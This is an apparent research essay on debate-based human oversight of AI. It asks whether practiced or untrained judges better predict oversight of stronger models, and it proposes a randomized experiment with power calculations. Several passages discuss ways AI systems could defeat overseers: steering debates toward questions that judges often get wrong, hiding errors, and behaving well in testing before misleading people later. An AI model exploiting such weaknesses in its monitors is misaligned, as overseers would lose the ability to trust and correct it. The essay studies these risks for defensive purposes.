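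Hilton's *UK AISI Alignment Team* (2025), the series of forum posts in which this sketch appeared, also includes a post by Geoffrey Irving on systematic human errors. Irving separates the people who answer questions from the procedure that consults them. He counts judges' training as part of the procedure, along with the structure of the debate and the rules for when to ask a person. The claim that needs evidence is that the procedure and the people are safe together, so a debate with trained judges and the same debate with untrained judges are two different systems. A developer that cut its judges' training from a month to a day could not keep relying on earlier tests.

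Irving then assumes only that people are wrong on at most a share ε of the questions, and that nobody knows which ones, rather than hoping that they are right. To allow for these errors, the debate can let the debater who attacks a statement overrule the human answers on up to that share of questions. With ideal players, the debater who defends the statement then wins only if some argument for it would survive any set of errors within that limit.

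The rule may be too strict to be useful. The human answers that bear on any one statement are a tiny share of all possible answers, so the attacker might be able to overrule all of them and stay within the allowance. The share of answers that are wrong also depends on which questions are asked. Suppose judges are wrong on 1% of the questions people normally ask. If debaters learn to steer towards those questions, so that they come up 40 times as often, the judges will be wrong 40% of the time without having become any worse. Tests on ordinary questions would miss this with either kind of judge, so the test questions have to come from debates between trained debaters.

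The value of ε is also hard to find without an answer key. One of Irving's options is to give some of the questions to larger teams with more expertise and time, then compare their answers with those of the regular judges. Highly practiced experts would then help measure the regular judges' errors, even if they never did the everyday judging. His other option is to raise ε until the system stops making progress, then reduce it slightly. That would produce a usable setting but wouldn't measure how often people are wrong.

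Much of this appears among UK AISI's research priorities. Its questions on systematic human error include whether to give confident raters more weight, whether discussion or extra time helps, and whether people ignore an AI assistant or follow it slavishly. A second group of questions is about running oversight methods with people in place of machines. One proposal is to test prover-estimator debate, the protocol that Buhl and colleagues had in mind, in which one debater breaks a conclusion into smaller claims and the other assigns a probability to each. This is meant to stop long arguments with hidden flaws from winning. People are unlikely to do this well in their first session, so such tests would need practiced players. A third group covers auditing AI systems that may be scheming. None of the questions is directly about how practiced and naive judges differ. The closest is whether people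 can learn how much time to give each decision.

### Why neither kind of judge settles the question for superhuman systems

Suppose thorough tests with today's best debaters find that practiced judges are right 84% of the time and naive judges 62%. Those results are compatible with a future in which stronger debaters expose every flaw in each other's arguments and practiced judges reach 95%, but also with one in which a superhuman debater brings both groups below 50%. Comparing the groups shows how much practice helps with today's systems, but not how either group would do with different debaters, because both were tested with the same ones.

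*Automated alignment is harder than you think* gives reasons to expect the change to be for the worse. As in judge hacking, training on human approval favors the mistakes that reviewers are least likely to catch. An AI may also make kinds of mistakes that people never make, or rely on arguments that no human can follow. Bowkis and colleagues recommend selecting and training judges carefully, but expect that this won't be enough because human judgment is fundamentally limited.

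They also doubt that breaking a hard question into parts will leave people with only easy ones. Someone may still have to decide how much an experiment on one AI model can show about whether the next model is scheming. Experts could disagree about this, but current proposals assume that one person can give the right answer. Of the five bottlenecks in human supervision that Voudouris and colleagues list, practice might ease biased judgment and limited attention. It seems less likely to help with contested values or work beyond human expertise.

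Experiments can partly narrow the gap. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having one team instruct an AI to hide errors in a collection of research papers while another team tries to find them with AI help, which would test judges against deliberate concealment. But they note that researchers can currently test their methods reliably only on systems weaker than humans. Today's models also lie in experiments because someone tells them to, and a system with its own reasons for lying might lie differently.

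For this reason, Buhl and colleagues base their argument about superhuman systems on a theory of how the best debaters would play, rather than inferring safety from judges' scores alone. Trial debates with people are meant to support one premise of the argument. They do not think anyone could make the argument convincingly with current techniques. Even the finished version would apply only where a few errors do little damage and the developer can keep correcting the system. If a single undetected error could be catastrophic, low error rates from practiced judges, naive judges or both would not be enough.

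## What experiment would show which judges predict future oversight better?

Researchers could settle part of the dispute by training some people to judge weaker models, leaving similar people untrained, and then testing everyone on stronger models. No published experiment appears to have done this with human judges. In its agenda, UK AISI asks for research on how to design human oversight experiments, beginning with small trials. Several recent studies that randomly assigned practice suggest what such an experiment would need to get right.

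### Experiments that assigned practice at random

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) came closest to running such an experiment in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*. They had 420 students answer 30 questions about science, logic and probability. About half of the students then discussed five of their answers with a language model, for up to five minutes each. For each student, the model argued for the right answer in all of the first four conversations or for the wrong answer in all four. Some randomly chosen students learned the right answer after each conversation. In the fifth conversation, the model always argued against a correct answer that the student felt very sure of.

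| Students persuaded of the wrong answer in the fifth conversation | Model had been right four times | Model had been wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| With feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Without feedback | 38% | 48% |

Feedback taught students how far to trust the particular model advising them. It protected them from a model that kept misleading them, but it made them much easier to fool when a model that had always been right began to argue for a wrong answer. This should worry developers, because a system could behave well throughout testing and mislead its overseers later. Students who got no feedback didn't clearly distinguish between the two models.

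The students may not have become better at judging arguments. Feedback had a similar effect on the other half of the 420, who saw only a one-line hint from the AI and no argument. After four right hints, 25% of them followed a wrong one, compared with 6% after four wrong hints. An experiment on practiced judges therefore has to prevent them from succeeding merely by learning how often the AI is right. Jones and colleagues also didn't test any students on a stronger model than the one those students had learned about.

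Milička and colleagues taught Czech participants to recognize GPT-4o's writing, but they never took feedback away from those who had been getting it, so we don't know how much of the improvement would have lasted without it.

In *Training humans for synthetic face image detection* (Rehman, Meier and colleagues, 2025), 184 participants judged 16 faces, half of them real, and then either received training or took a coffee break before judging 16 more. The trained group scored 2.79 points higher afterwards but also mistook more real faces for fakes. Rehman and colleagues expect future image generators to require new training guidelines.

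Random assignment matters even when two groups look alike. In *Training human super-recognizers’ detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025) recruited their trained and untrained participants separately. In one experiment, the untrained "super-recognizers", people with an exceptional ability to recognize faces, had done better on two earlier face tests than the trained ones. That imbalance would have hidden some of the benefit of training, but in another study an imbalance could just as easily have exaggerated the benefit.

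The idea of having people practice with one AI before switching to a better one goes back at least to *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*. In its experiment, workers spent 75 rounds with an AI that was right 80% of the time, then 75 with a version that was right 85% of the time. The researchers generated the correct labels at random, so workers could learn where the AI failed but not how to do the task. Every worker had practiced, and they all kept getting feedback after the switch, so the results can't show how practiced workers would have compared with new ones.

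### The proposed design

1. Recruit one pool of people, ideally from the workforce that developers use, and give everyone a short test of starting ability.
2. Assign them at random to practice in judging, unrelated practice or no practice.
3. Have the people who practice judging spend about 40 hours on debates and consultancies between weaker models, with equal time on each method and feedback after every verdict.
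4. Test them and some of the untrained people on the same weaker models, without feedback. A study that stopped here would publish these scores.
5. Test the practiced judges, the people with unrelated practice and a fresh set of untrained people on stronger models, again without feedback. Use subjects and question sources that nobody in the experiment has seen.
6. Repeat the fifth step whenever a considerably stronger model appears.

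*Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) offers some precedent for separating practice from the test. Its participants estimated the probability that a cell was of a certain type. They first saw the true answers, then saw an AI's predictions instead, and then took a test with a $4 bonus at stake.

The people with unrelated practice would spend as long on the same website as the practiced judges, for the same pay, and use the same models for a task such as editing text. If they later judged debates as well as the practiced judges did, the benefit would have come from familiarity with the website or with AI. This is a real possibility, since *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) reports that people became less susceptible to persuasive AI after playing the part of a language model in training, without any practice at judging.

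*quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments 2* recommends training judges on exactly the quantity that the oversight method is meant to produce. For example, if developers will use a judge's stated probability as a reward, judges should practice stating probabilities and receive scores for them. The share of wrong answers in consultancy should also differ between practice and test, so that judges can't rely on the level of suspicion they learned in practice.

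Changing the model, the subject and the question source at once would make a bad result hard to explain. Part of the test should pair the new model with familiar subjects, and another part should pair the old model with new subjects. Researchers would also have to confirm that the newer model is a harder opponent, since training against deception could make a more capable model worse at lying. They could get some indication by having the old and new models debate each other in front of people outside the experiment.

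Researchers should also try to test everyone they assigned to practice, including those who quit. Otherwise, if weaker judges quit, the average score could rise without anyone improving.

### Scoring the predictions

The definition of "later accuracy" in this experiment depends on who the overseers will be. If developers train their overseers on earlier models, the best available measure is the practiced judges' accuracy with the stronger model. Suppose that, with the weaker model, practiced judges were right 84% of the time and untrained people 70%. If the practiced judges then score 82% with the stronger model, their earlier score was off by two points and the untrained people's by 12. If they score 72%, the untrained people's score was the better prediction, even though the overseers will be trained.

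If developers will instead use untrained people, the right target is the untrained group's later accuracy. Researchers can make both comparisons from the same data. They can also check which group better predicted debate's advantage over consultancy, which matters more to a developer choosing between those two methods.

One new model gives only one such comparison, and either group could win it by luck. Researchers can get more comparisons without waiting years by training people on models from several years ago and testing them on a series of later ones. They should use practice models with downloadable weights where possible. Jones and colleagues' first experiment used GPT-4.5, which OpenAI has since retired, so nobody can now give new participants the same adviser.

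### How many judges would it take?

For a comparison between two groups of equal size, the number of independent verdicts needed in each is approximately

n = 2p(1 − p)(1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

where p is the typical accuracy and d is the difference that researchers want to detect. The 1.96 comes from a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 from wanting an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With accuracy near 75% and a difference of 10 points, n is 294.

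Testing whether practice changes debate's advantage over consultancy takes more verdicts. There are now four groups, one for each combination of judge (practiced or untrained) and format (debate or consultancy). The interaction is the difference between debate's advantage with practiced judges and its advantage with untrained judges, so all four groups add random error to the estimate. The 2 in the formula therefore becomes a 4, and detecting a 10-point interaction takes 588 independent verdicts per group, or 2,352 in total.

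Verdicts from the same person aren't independent, because a good judge tends to be right repeatedly. If each judge gives m verdicts and the correlation between them is r, researchers must multiply the number of verdicts by

1 + (m − 1)r

The estimates by Michael and colleagues of how much judges differ imply an r of roughly 0.02 for debates between people and 0.3 for sessions with an AI consultant, although few sessions support the higher figure. With 20 verdicts per judge, the effect on the number of people is large:

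| r | Correction | Verdicts per cell | Judges per cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 1.38 | 811 | 41 |
| 0.05 | 1.95 | 1,147 | 58 |
| 0.3 | 6.7 | 3,940 | 197 |

Asking each judge for more verdicts helps only up to a point. If r is the correlation between one judge's verdicts, they never provide more information than 1/r independent verdicts would, which is about three when r is 0.3. Untrained judges should give only a few verdicts each, because judging gives them practice. With four verdicts each and an r of 0.05, their cells would need about 170 people. Verdicts on the same question are also correlated, so the experiment needs many questions as well as many judges.

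This is affordable. With an r of 0.05, the two practiced cells need 116 people, and 40 hours of practice at the $35 an hour that Khan and colleagues paid would cost about $162,000. The unrelated practice would cost at least as much again. Having each judge use both methods would reduce the number of people needed, because differences in general ability would cancel out, but experience with one method might affect how people used the other.

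### Existing studies are too small

The next table shows the smallest accuracy gap between debate and consultancy that each of three human studies had an 80% chance of detecting, assuming accuracy near 75% and independent verdicts.

| Study | Debate verdicts | Consultancy verdicts | Smallest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | 154 | 96 | 16 points |
| Carro and colleagues | 92 | 80 | 19 points |
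| Rahman and colleagues | 448 | 448 | 8 points |

Michael and colleagues found a gap of ten points, but a study of that size would miss a real ten-point gap more than half the time. They also treated the sessions as independent, although the same 19 people supplied all of them. Rahman and colleagues collected enough verdicts to compare two methods, but splitting them between practiced and untrained judges would leave 224 verdicts per cell, well short of the 588 needed.

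*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* shows how a standard calculation can make a small sample look adequate. Carro and colleagues planned to detect a conventionally "medium" interaction, which required only 20 people in each of ten groups. In a two-by-two design with accuracy near 75%, a medium interaction would mean that debate helped practiced judges by about 43 percentage points more than it helped untrained ones.

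Effects that large do occur. In Jones and colleagues' experiment, a good record made the model 46 points more persuasive with feedback and 10 points less persuasive without it. About 50 people per cell were enough to detect this interaction of 56 points. But presentation seems to have much smaller effects in debates. Liu and colleagues tested four ways of exploiting judges' biases and estimated that each moved verdicts by 7 to 11 points. With 369 people, they could detect the combined effect but none of the four separately.

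### What each result would mean

| Result with stronger models | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| Practiced judges keep their lead over both other groups | Skill in judging carries over, and studies of beginners underrate trained overseers |
| Both kinds of practice help equally | Familiarity explains the benefit, and a cheap introduction may replace most training |
| The practiced judges' lead disappears | They had mostly learned about the weaker models |
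| Practiced judges do worse than untrained people | Practice taught habits that stronger models can exploit |
| Debate has the same advantage in every group | Either kind of judge can be used to compare methods |
| Debate's advantage depends on practice | Developers must test each method on the kind of judge who will use it |

Several of these could happen together. For instance, practiced judges might keep their lead in debate but lose it in consultancy, which would fit the view that another expert's rebuttals make a judge's skills last longer.

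An experiment with 588 independent verdicts per cell would miss a five-point interaction about seven times in ten, and detecting one reliably would take four times as many verdicts. Researchers who find no difference should therefore report the range of effects that the data allow, and not treat the result as evidence that either kind of judge will do.

The ranking of the groups would also matter little if they all did worse than someone who simply accepted the AI's answer. *Confirmation bias* recommends making that comparison for any oversight method, and checking whether performance holds up as problems get harder and models become more capable.

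Like earlier studies, even a large and well-run experiment would need questions whose answers can be checked. Researchers could choose questions that will be answered soon, such as the results of experiments in progress, so that no model could have memorized the answers. People could still settle those questions eventually, which may not be true of the questions a superhuman system raises. UK AISI's agenda similarly assumes that the quality of an AI's output is knowable, at least in theory.

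No present model is superhuman in every respect, so applying the results to superhuman AI always requires extrapolation. Repeating the test across several generations of models would make that extrapolation more reliable. If the practiced judges' lead fell from 14 points to 10 and then to 6, developers would have good reason to doubt that it would last much longer. If it stayed at 14, they could plan on training their overseers, though a system that argued in a way no earlier model could might still end the lead in a single generation.
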